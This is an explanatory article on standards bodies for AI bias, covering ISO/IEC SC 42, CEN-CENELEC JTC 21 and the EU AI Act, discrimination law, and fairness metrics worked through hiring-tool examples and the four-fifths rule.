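# Multi-stakeholder standards bodies for AI conduct and bias: composition, legitimacy and track record

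## What a multi-stakeholder standards body is

A multi-stakeholder standards body is an organisation in which companies and civil society groups, often joined by academics and public authorities, write rules that others may choose to follow. Such bodies have written rules on how to manage a forest and on how an internet company should answer a government that wants a user's data. Since about 2017 they have also worked on artificial intelligence, including how a developer should look for bias in a system and respond to it. Nobody elects their members, and they cannot fine anyone. Their documents still influence many organisations outside the membership, because buyers write them into contracts, courts may treat them as a guide to reasonable behaviour, and some laws refer to them.

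### Standards, conduct and checking

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) is the European Union's basic law on standard-setting. It defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, and with which compliance is not compulsory. It recognises only three international bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

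The usual international definition, quoted on the Croatian standards institute's page *Standard* (HZN), also requires consensus. In standards work, that means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, which is less than unanimity. The earlier wording in ISO (1976) was more demanding, expecting a standard to have the cooperation, and the consensus or general approval, of all the interests it affected. The later definition does not specify who must reach consensus, and much of the current argument about AI standards concerns that question.

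A broader definition of "standard" than the EU's is more useful here because several of the relevant bodies appointed themselves. Under this definition, a standard is a document agreed by a recognised or self-appointed body. It sets requirements or guidance for repeated use and is voluntary unless law or contract makes it binding.

Many standards exist to make products work together. In *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recalls the contest between the Blu-ray and HD DVD disc formats, in which governments had little reason to get involved. A conduct standard, by contrast, sets out how an AI system, or its maker, must behave towards people. For example, it might require the developer of a hiring tool to test whether the tool rejects women more often than men. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since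 a standard for a child's booster seat also protects people. But engineers understand well how to measure and test a booster seat, as the institute points out, whereas a requirement that a system be fair involves a value judgement.

Writing a standard is separate from checking whether anyone meets it. The checking is called conformity assessment, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes as the process of demonstrating that a product, service, process, system or person meets the relevant requirements. Either the maker or an outside auditor can do it. Certification is an independent body's written assurance of the result. ISO publishes standards but does not assess or certify conformity, so a company that wants a certificate has to go to a separate certification firm.

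### Three families of bodies

Simpson, an engineer who chaired a corporate advisory group at the IEEE's standards arm, sorts standards bodies by whether their participants are individuals, nations or organisations. Sorting them also by what they issue gives a workable classification.

ISO is a federation of 170 national standards bodies, according to its *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). In 2017 ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The American national body, ANSI, runs its secretariat. Companies cannot join SC 42 directly; their staff join a national body, which sends them to the committee. International organisations can take part as liaisons, and ISO's published list includes Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). By July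 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and had 48 in preparation, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. One of the published documents covers unwanted bias in machine learning.

The European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of two regional bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, it adopts international standards, including those of SC 42, where they are suitable, and writes European ones where EU law or European needs require something else. Much of its current work responds to a European Commission request for standards to support the EU AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. A company that follows such a standard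 may be presumed to comply with the law. The same Luxembourg data sheet lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in preparation. A standard on quality management has been published, but the one on managing bias, prEN 18283, was still a draft in July 2026.

National membership alone does not bring in anyone but industry, so the European Union's regulation requires the European bodies to "encourage and facilitate" the participation of small firms, consumer organisations, and environmental and social groups. A third recognised European body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), works by direct participation rather than national membership, according to a recital of the regulation. The Commission left ETSI out of its AI request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

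**Professional associations and membership partnerships** let people or organisations join directly rather than through a national body. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, runs two kinds of standards project. Anyone may take part in individual-based projects, according to IEEE SA's *Individual Membership Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. In the other kind, each organisation has one vote, and IEEE SA's *Entity Membership Frequently Asked Questions* lists companies, government agencies, universities and nonprofits among those eligible.

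Partnership on AI is a looser body. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched it to recommend best practices on matters including fairness, and each had a seat on its ten-member board (Fortune, 2016). Its membership has since broadened a great deal, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-expression group Article 19 as partners, alongside Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI. The partnership issues recommendations and tools, which are standards only in the wider sense because no state has recognised it as a standards body.

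Some initiatives both write a standard and oversee the assessments against it. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) does this for forest management. Its members, who number over 1,000 by its own count, are divided into economic, environmental and social chambers of equal weight. Certification firms do the audits, and an FSC programme checks the firms. Membership is separate from certification, as FSC's American branch explains, so an environmental group with no forest of its own can help write a standard that timber companies will have to meet.

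The Global Network Initiative, founded in 2008, applies a similar idea to technology companies. According to MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative*, it arose after public concern that such companies had been complicit in restricting expression in China and elsewhere, and it guides them in answering government demands to block communication or hand over private data. Its board has members from companies, civil society, universities and investors. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* explains that this board accredits the independent assessors who examine member companies. An FSC auditor, by contrast, examines a forest or a supply chain. The Fair Labor Association, whose members include businesses, universities and civil society groups, also works at company level. It assesses how member companies apply a code on working conditions in their suppliers' factories.

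### Regulators, lobbies and advisers

A regulator can compel companies to comply with the law. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, for example, began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 and can act against a company that breaks it. JTC 21 has no such power over companies, whether or not they use its texts. The word "standard" can mislead, because governments sometimes use it for their own binding rules, such as the American federal standard for child car seats.

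A trade association, such as DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies in Brussels, speaks for one side. It may have a view on every line of a draft standard, and it may employ people who sit on the committee, but it does not need to reach agreement with a trade union or a consumer group before it publishes a position. Partnership on AI's *About Us* states that the partnership is not a trade group or advocacy organisation, and its mixed membership is better evidence of this than the statement itself.

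Advisory bodies are easier to confuse with standards bodies because their membership can be just as broad. A Commission expert group is a panel that the European Commission sets up for advice, which it can ignore. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which the Commission lists in its register of expert groups, has a firmer basis because the Act requires it. The European Commission's *Article 67* requires the Commission to appoint a balanced selection of members from industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia. The Forum may prepare opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, asks for them.

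The European Commission chose 174 members of the EU AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applicants (European Commission, *AI Advisory Forum*). The Act gives permanent seats to five other institutions, including CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Only 36 of the 174 represent registered non-profits, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL has a member on the Forum and has campaigned for a stronger civil society voice in it. The Forum first met in June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights group and one from an AI analytics company (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

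The Forum is multi-stakeholder, but it can only advise on standards, not adopt them. Oddly, the law requires balance in the Forum but only calls for encouraging participation in the bodies that write the standards, such as JTC 21.

### Two hard cases

A company that publishes the rules it wants its chatbot to follow, invites public comment, and changes some of the rules in response is consulting the public. This does not make it a multi-stakeholder body, even if thousands of people take part, because the company chooses the questions, decides which answers to use, and needs nobody else's agreement to the final text. It would begin to become one if it handed the decision to a panel on which it held only some of the seats and bound itself to the result.

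A company's rules can still become part of a standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, described how in an interview for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*. Drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and contributors who already have an internal policy can offer it as the framework. The outcome counts as a standard because other participants can then contest it.

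That presupposes other participants. A committee may be open to everyone and still attract only firms, and some people report something close to this from inside JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded from its interviews that large technology companies can be nearly the only voice in some of the committee's working groups. Several interviewees were anonymous and the organisation has a clear position, so the claim is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens. JTC 21 as a whole does include trade unionists and other civil society experts.

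If a multi-stakeholder body is one in which companies and civil society take part in writing the rules, allowing both to join is not enough. A committee made up only of firms may be a good standards body, and nobody would mind that for a disc format, but it is not a multi-stakeholder one. This definition may mean that civil society groups can cost a committee the label by not participating, but the label only describes who wrote the text, and the document is a standard under EU law either way. More usefully, the definition allows a committee to count as multi-stakeholder even when a particular document drafted by one of its working groups does not.

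### From screw threads to bias

Engineers wrote the early standards, which covered such things as the pitch of a screw thread, so that a nut from one factory would fit a bolt from another. Corporate Europe Observatory draws on *Engineering Rules*, a history in which JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy argue that engineers supplied useful standards much sooner than the market would have, and that governments were rarely willing to set them. National bodies appeared in the early twentieth century, and ISO emerged during and after the Second World War. From the 1980s, industry consortia took on more of the work, and standards spread from products to the way organisations run themselves, first in quality assurance and later in environmental management and social responsibility. A buyer who cannot inspect a distant supplier can ask for a certificate that the supplier manages quality in a known way,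 and a certificate can also cover pollution or working hours. As standards expanded into these areas, it became harder to maintain that they were a matter for engineers and companies alone.

AI bias became a subject for standards bodies partly because of industry. ISO and the IEC began work on AI in 2017, before most countries had an AI strategy. The Ada Lovelace Institute attributes this to companies, which wanted a clear and coherent approach to AI and had their own reasons to limit its risks. In 2021 SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, agreed to ballot its members on a project about unwanted bias.

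The other route was European law. Since 1985 the EU has written the essential requirements for many products into legislation and left the technical detail to standards that the Commission requests, known as harmonised standards. For decades these covered matters like the flammability of toys. Meanwhile, governments in the Netherlands, Australia and elsewhere had falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud on the basis of biased algorithms. The AI Act set out to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and its drafters kept the same method. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell note that harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights.

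Natalia Giorgi of ETUC asked how anyone can technically translate human rights into standards. The Commission replied to such doubts that its request stresses inclusiveness and the need for fundamental rights expertise. In December 2025, the international bodies ISO, the IEC and the ITU also pledged in a joint statement to build socio-technical questions into their standards and to deepen their understanding of human rights. Even a single word can be difficult to translate. The Commission's request calls for "representative" data, which JTC 21 has to turn into something a developer can check, and the Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether representativeness is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question.

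## What bias and discrimination mean, and what can be measured

Like "representative", the word "bias" causes trouble for standards committees because it has several meanings. In ordinary speech it is an accusation, but a statistician can use it as a neutral description. Courts are more concerned with discrimination, which is a different concept. Anyone writing a requirement about bias has to decide which of these it concerns. A developer can measure a difference between two groups with a spreadsheet, but that measurement won't show whether the difference is unfair or unlawful.

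### Bias, unfairness and discrimination

Engineers often use "bias" as a neutral term. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias in AI, defines it as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. A hiring tool that prefers applicants with a driving licence is biased in this sense, but that preference is reasonable for a delivery driving job. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for Europe's public equality bodies, Mittelstadt (2024) points out that a system that classifies people or predicts outcomes cannot work without this kind of bias.

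In its critical sense, bias is a difference that someone has good reason to object to. One of Mittelstadt's examples is a system for classifying skin cancer that does worse on darker skin, perhaps because its training data is imbalanced. Another is a CV-screening tool that has learned to associate career breaks with poor performance and so marks down people who took parental leave. The European Commission also defines algorithmic bias in this critical sense, as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes (quoted in Deman, 2026, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*). This definition is narrower than the ISO wording, because a system can treat groups very differently without making errors.

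The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but it does not define bias. Mittelstadt expects the European standards to offer ways to measure such biases, but not to determine which are illegal. Standards writers tend to use the term "unwanted" bias, which doesn't specify who doesn't want it. The stated scope of JTC 21's bias standard referred to bias unwanted by the provider and the deployer, which leaves out people affected by the system, such as rejected applicants.

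"Bias" is clearest as a term for a systematic difference in how a system treats or performs for different groups. "Discrimination" is then treatment or an effect that the law forbids because it disadvantages people on a protected ground such as sex or ethnic origin. Much bias in this sense is lawful. Discrimination can affect a single person, so some of it is hard to detect in statistics.

### What the law forbids

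EU law separates direct from indirect discrimination. Discrimination is direct when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It is indirect when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Greek rule that all candidates for police school, male or female, had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded far more women than men, so it was lawful only if the job required it.

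AI systems more often raise questions of indirect discrimination. Deman explains that most of them rely on neutral data that correlates strongly with a protected characteristic, rather than taking the characteristic itself as an input. Lawyers call such data a proxy. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for ethnic origin. One exception is the Dutch tax authorities' system for detecting errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims, which used nationality itself as a risk factor and gave non-citizens higher risk scores.

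American employment law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating people worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court added disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court held that the absence of a discriminatory motive did not excuse them, and Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

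*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes three steps in a disparate-impact claim that goes to trial. First, the claimant has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Statistics matter most in the first step, but they are not enough even there. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the unskilled jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the better ones mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court required them to identify the hiring practice responsible. For an AI tool, that would mean separating the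 tool's effect from that of the recruiter who reads its shortlist.

An employer also cannot simply change results because they show a racial disparity. New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable if it kept the results. A developer who sets a lower pass mark for one ethnic group to even out pass rates runs a similar risk.

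### Measuring a hiring tool

Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, and the tool selects 40 of them along with 10 unqualified people. In group B, 20 are qualified, and the tool selects 16 of them along with 4 unqualified people. Every applicant is a true positive (TP, qualified and selected), a false positive (FP, unqualified but selected), a false negative (FN, qualified but rejected) or a true negative (TN, unqualified and rejected). The usual measures are fractions calculated from these counts.

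| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | TP, FP, FN, TN | 40, 10, 10, 40 | 16, 4, 4, 76 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B it is 20% / 50%, or 0.40.

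Whether this tool is biased depends on which row of the table is used to judge it. Selected candidates are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from, and qualified applicants in both groups have an 80% chance of selection. But applicants in group B are selected less than half as often as those in group A, and unqualified applicants in group A are four times as likely to be selected as unqualified applicants in group B. That last difference may sound like an odd complaint in hiring, but in a criminal court the "positive" result is a high-risk label, and a false positive can mean time in jail for someone who would have committed no crime.

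A tool that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would take 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, and its impact ratio would also be 0.40. The ratio therefore measures a difference in outcomes, not the tool's errors. That difference may come from the tool, but it may equally come from unequal schooling, where the employer advertised, or how the employer defined "qualified".

Changing the tool to improve one figure spoils another. The table below compares the original with two possible adjustments.

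| Version of the tool | Impact ratio (lower / higher rate) | Precision, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% |
| Select 12 more unqualified people from B | 0.64 | 80%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Select only 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people from A | 1.00 | 80%, 80% | 32%, 80% | 8%, 5% |

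The first adjustment makes the error rates equal, but half of those selected from group B are now unqualified. The second makes the selection rates equal by turning away 24 qualified people from group A whom the original tool would have selected, and nobody in group B gains a place.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became well known through COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both were right, and that they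 could hardly have avoided disagreeing. Her explanation is one equation, in which p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that really is positive:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

This is arithmetic and holds however the tool works. Precision determines how many false positives there are for each true positive. The true positive rate and the base rate determine how many true positives there are, and dividing the false positives by the number of people who are really negative gives the false positive rate. In the hiring example, group A has a base rate of 0.5, which gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Group B has a base rate of 0.2, which gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If precision and the true positive rate are the same for both groups, different base rates must produce different false positive rates. In the COMPAS data, 51% of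 Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

The equation allows all three measures to be equal in two cases. Either the base rates are equal, or the tool never selects an unqualified person, which makes both false positive rates zero. For example, all three measures would be equal for a tool that selected 40 of the 50 qualified applicants in group A, 16 of the 20 in group B and nobody else.

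Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They wanted three things at once:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70% are in fact qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
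- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They showed that all three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. In the hiring example, calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it. The balance conditions require unqualified people to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and qualified people to have the same average score, y, in both groups. Then 50x + 50y = 50 for group A, and 80x + 20y = 20 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If both groups had 50 qualified members, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist.

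Calibration is stricter than equal precision because it also covers the people the tool rejects. In group A, 10 of the 50 rejected applicants are qualified (20%), compared with 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). The tool is therefore not calibrated, even though selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. Calibration also rules out the second exception, a tool that selects only qualified people but misses some of them, because the proportion of qualified people among those it rejects still differs between the groups.

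Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and the two balance conditions can all hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. This also applies to scores that people assign, because the result does not depend on how the scores are produced. A tool that gives up calibration can satisfy both balance conditions, much as the first adjustment in the table above equalizes error rates. When base rates differ, equal average scores for whole groups, the counterpart of equal selection rates, are incompatible with calibration, and also with the two balance conditions taken together.

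All of this takes the base rates as given, but they may be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about how the labels were produced. In hiring data, "qualified" may mean only that a manager once gave a similar person a good rating, and reoffending is usually measured by arrests. Suppose managers had underrated group B, and 40 of its applicants were qualified rather than the recorded 20. The tool selects 20 people from the group, so it would find at most half of the qualified applicants. The rate calculated from the records would still be 80%, and no other formula applied to the same records would reveal the error.

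Mathematics therefore only narrows the choice of measure. A committee can rule out a standard that demands equal precision, equal error rates and equal selection rates from every tool, because ordinarily no tool could comply. It can also work out the drawbacks of each remaining option and who would bear them. It still has to decide which error matters most, and that varies with the use. There is a strong case for prioritising the false positive rate where the consequence is detention. In hiring, many people would put the qualified applicant's chances first. Equal selection rates make most sense to someone who distrusts the records of who is qualified, or who thinks the difference in qualifications is itself the injustice. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a definition, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so choosing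 a measure also raises the question of who can legitimately make that decision for everyone else.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for one of these measures comes from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring tool, at 0.40, is well below that threshold. That would not make it unlawful, since the employer could still try to show that the tool predicts job performance. The guidelines also say that a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and that a larger gap may not if the numbers are small.

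The qualifications matter because the impact ratio doesn't account for sample size. If an employer has 10 applicants from each group and selects 5 from one and 2 from the other, the ratio is again 0.40, but drawing 7 of the 20 names at random would produce a gap at least that large about 35% of the time. With 100 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap. In a large sample, even a small difference can be unlikely to arise by chance. In 2014 a federal appeals court found that Black police officers in Boston had shown that a drug test on hair samples had a disparate impact on them, although they passed it nearly as often as white officers did. The ratio was well above four-fifths, but over eight years the difference was too consistent to attribute to chance.

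The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. A test that passes 95% of one group and 80% of another has an impact ratio of 0.84, which clears the threshold, but it fails members of the second group four times as often. The stage of selection being measured matters too. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written exam that 80% of white candidates for promotion passed, but only 54% of Black candidates. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed that the overall promotion rate was higher for Black candidates than for white candidates. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the exam had still excluded the individuals who failed it. Six years later, four of the justices described the four-fifths rule as only a rule of thumb for the courts. New York City's audit law for hiring tools requires impact ratios but sets no pass mark.

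The guidelines may not last much longer, because in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional. It argued that liability for disparities alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued, and that disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. On this view, selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. The argument has some support from a 2026 Supreme Court decision that read a similar limit into the Voting Rights Act. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that former leaders of the employment agencies object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that decades of Supreme Court decisions have found no conflict between the two halves of Title VII.

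The opinion is the executive branch's position and does not bind the courts, and the statute still provides for disparate-impact claims. It has still had effects. OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent its proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's published agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The publication noted that no final rule had yet appeared and that the change would not govern how other agencies apply the guidelines.

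The Office of Legal Counsel and the defenders of disparate impact disagree less about statistics than their dispute suggests. The Office accepts that a disparity can be evidence of intentional discrimination, and the defenders have never held that a ratio alone proves a case. A standards committee that made a ratio of 0.80 a pass mark would give it more authority than American law ever has.

### Groups too small to measure

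A tool can look fair to women and to Black applicants while disadvantaging Black women. Suppose it selects 10 of 50 Black women and 10 of 50 white men, but 30 of 50 Black men and 30 of 50 white women. The selection rate is then 40% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both 1.00. Yet the tool selects Black women at a third of the rate of Black men. Researchers call groups that combine several characteristics intersectional, and Mittelstadt warns that providers may ignore these groups when they decide for themselves which biases are unwanted.

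Small samples limit the obvious remedy, which is to measure every combination of characteristics. Two sexes, six ethnic categories, three age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 72 groups. With 200 applicants, the average group has fewer than three people. Even a group of eight is too small to support firm conclusions. If the tool selects two of the eight, the selection rate is 25%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. If the reference group's rate is 50%, the tool could be nearly excluding these applicants or favouring them. Selecting one more would raise the impact ratio from 0.50 to 0.75. Testing 72 groups at the conventional 5% level would also produce three or four false alarms on average, even if the tool had no bias.

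The Uniform Guidelines deal with this by not requiring the calculation for groups that make up less than 2% of the relevant workforce. That avoids meaningless figures but leaves the smallest minorities without one, and readers can easily mistake a missing figure for a finding of no bias. An auditor can do better by stating that the data cannot support a conclusion and giving the confidence interval.

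Employers can also pool several years of records, or several firms can pool theirs, but this risks mixing different jobs and different versions of the tool. Developers can build a test set with enough people in each group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018) for commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. For a CV tool, a tester can change only the name or the dates of a career break and see whether the score changes. This works for a group of any size, but it shows only the effect of the details the tester changes.

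All these methods except the last require data on who belongs to which group. In some circumstances, the AI Act allows providers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. American policy is moving towards collecting less of this data. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers and other organisations give the government a breakdown of their workforce or membership by race and sex. The reports do not cover job applicants, so they cannot be used to calculate selection rates, but they do provide a benchmark for comparing an employer with others.

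### Bias as ideological slant

Since 2025 the US government has also used "bias" in a sense that none of these measures captures. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which bars federal agencies from buying AI models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas" (quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). Agencies may buy large language models, the kind behind chatbots, only if the models satisfy two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House Office of Management and Budget put the order into effect in December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies to require compliance with the principles in new contracts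 for such models.

The requirement applies only as a condition of selling to the federal government. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to act on the memorandum. It lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise, according to *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation.

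Political slant fits the neutral definition of bias. A model that writes flattering poems about one party's leader but refuses to write them about the other's treats the two leaders systematically differently, and a tester can measure this by counting refusals over many matched requests. Deciding which requests match is harder. If one politician has a criminal conviction and the other does not, an accurate model will describe them differently. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which cases deserve the same answer, just as an auditor of a hiring tool has to decide who counts as qualified.

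The two uses of "bias" can also conflict. The executive order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideological bias, and its examples include manipulating how a model represents race or sex. ISO/IEC TR 24027 lists reinforcing stereotypes among the unfair effects of AI. Suppose a model's stories nearly always make the surgeon a man, and its developer adjusts it so half the surgeons are women. A European customer could ask for that change as a correction of bias, and an American agency could object to it under a contract clause requiring the model to be unbiased.

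## What existing bias standards ask of developers

A standards committee can ask developers to look for bias and record what they find, or to publish a particular figure, even if its members cannot agree on how much bias is too much. It can also set a limit, but that is harder to agree on. ISO and the European standards bodies use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a developer can ignore every "should" and still claim to comply.

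### Three kinds of clause

A process clause requires the developer to carry out certain steps. For a tool that screens job applicants, it might read: "The provider shall identify groups that the tool may disadvantage, assess the tool for bias against them before release, decide whether treatment is necessary, and record its reasons." Suppose a developer assesses the tool for men and women and finds that it selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women. The developer writes that the gap reflects differences in experience, decides that no treatment is necessary, and releases the tool unchanged. The developer has complied with the clause. It would also comply if it left ethnic groups out of the assessment, as long as it recorded a reason for thinking they were not at risk.

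A measurement clause requires a figure: "The provider shall calculate the selection rate for each sex and ethnic group over the previous 12 months, and publish the rates, the impact ratio and the number of applicants." The same developer now has to publish an impact ratio of 0.40 for women, but can keep selling the tool. The developer may also be able to publish a more flattering figure. Suppose the tool ranks applicants and labels everyone above a low cut-off "suitable", which covers 90 of 100 men and 85 of 100 women. The published ratio is 0.94. If recruiters read only the top 20 names, and 18 of those are men, the ratio at the stage that matters is 0.11. The committee could prevent this by specifying the stage to measure, but it would need to know how recruiters use each type of tool.

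An outcome clause sets a limit, such as "The impact ratio shall not fall below 0.80 in any calendar year." The developer can no longer leave the ratio at 0.40, but can raise it without fixing the tool. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, adding 20 women at random from the 80 it rejected brings the ratio to 0.80. If only four of those 80 were qualified, the 20 would include one qualified woman on average, and most of the rest would presumably fail at interview. With enough applicants, a tool that selected people at random would also meet the limit.

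The choice of measure can reverse the result. The hiring tool in the earlier example had an impact ratio of 0.40, but it selected 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. It would fail the clause above but pass one that limited the gap in true positive rates to five percentage points.

Process clauses are also the easiest to audit. An auditor can check from the paperwork that a developer held a review and recorded a decision. Checking a selection rate requires data on applicants' sex and ethnic origin, which many developers don't have. Enforcing a limit requires enough of that data to rule out chance.

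### What the published texts contain

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee, has produced two texts specifically about bias: ISO/IEC TR 24027 in 2021 and ISO/IEC TS 12791 in 2024. The IEEE has its own standard, IEEE 7003-2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency rather than a multi-stakeholder body, published NIST SP 1270 in 2022. JTC 21's prEN 18283 is still a draft.

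| Text | Process | Measurement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Describes possible steps, requires none | Describes techniques, requires none | No limits |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Main content | Supports the choice of treatment | No limits |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Main content | Part of the evaluation | No limits |
| NIST SP 1270 | Voluntary guidance | Discusses testing, requires no figure | No limits |
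| prEN 18283 | Within its stated scope | Within its stated scope | Its scope mentions none |

The "TR" in TR 24027 stands for "technical report". As Mittelstadt explains, a technical report describes the state of the art and contains no requirements, recommendations or permissions, so a developer can't comply with TR 24027 or breach it. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, counts 23 types of bias in it. The report, ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), groups them by source. Some come from human habits of thought, such as looking for evidence that confirms existing beliefs. Others come from data, such as an unrepresentative sample, or from engineering decisions, such as the choice of algorithm.

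TR 24027 is less helpful on fairness. According to Mittelstadt, it defines a fair output as one that "respects established facts, beliefs and norms" and does not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. But a hiring tool may be unfair because it respects an established belief about who makes a good engineer, and the definition leaves open the main question of which discrimination is unjust.

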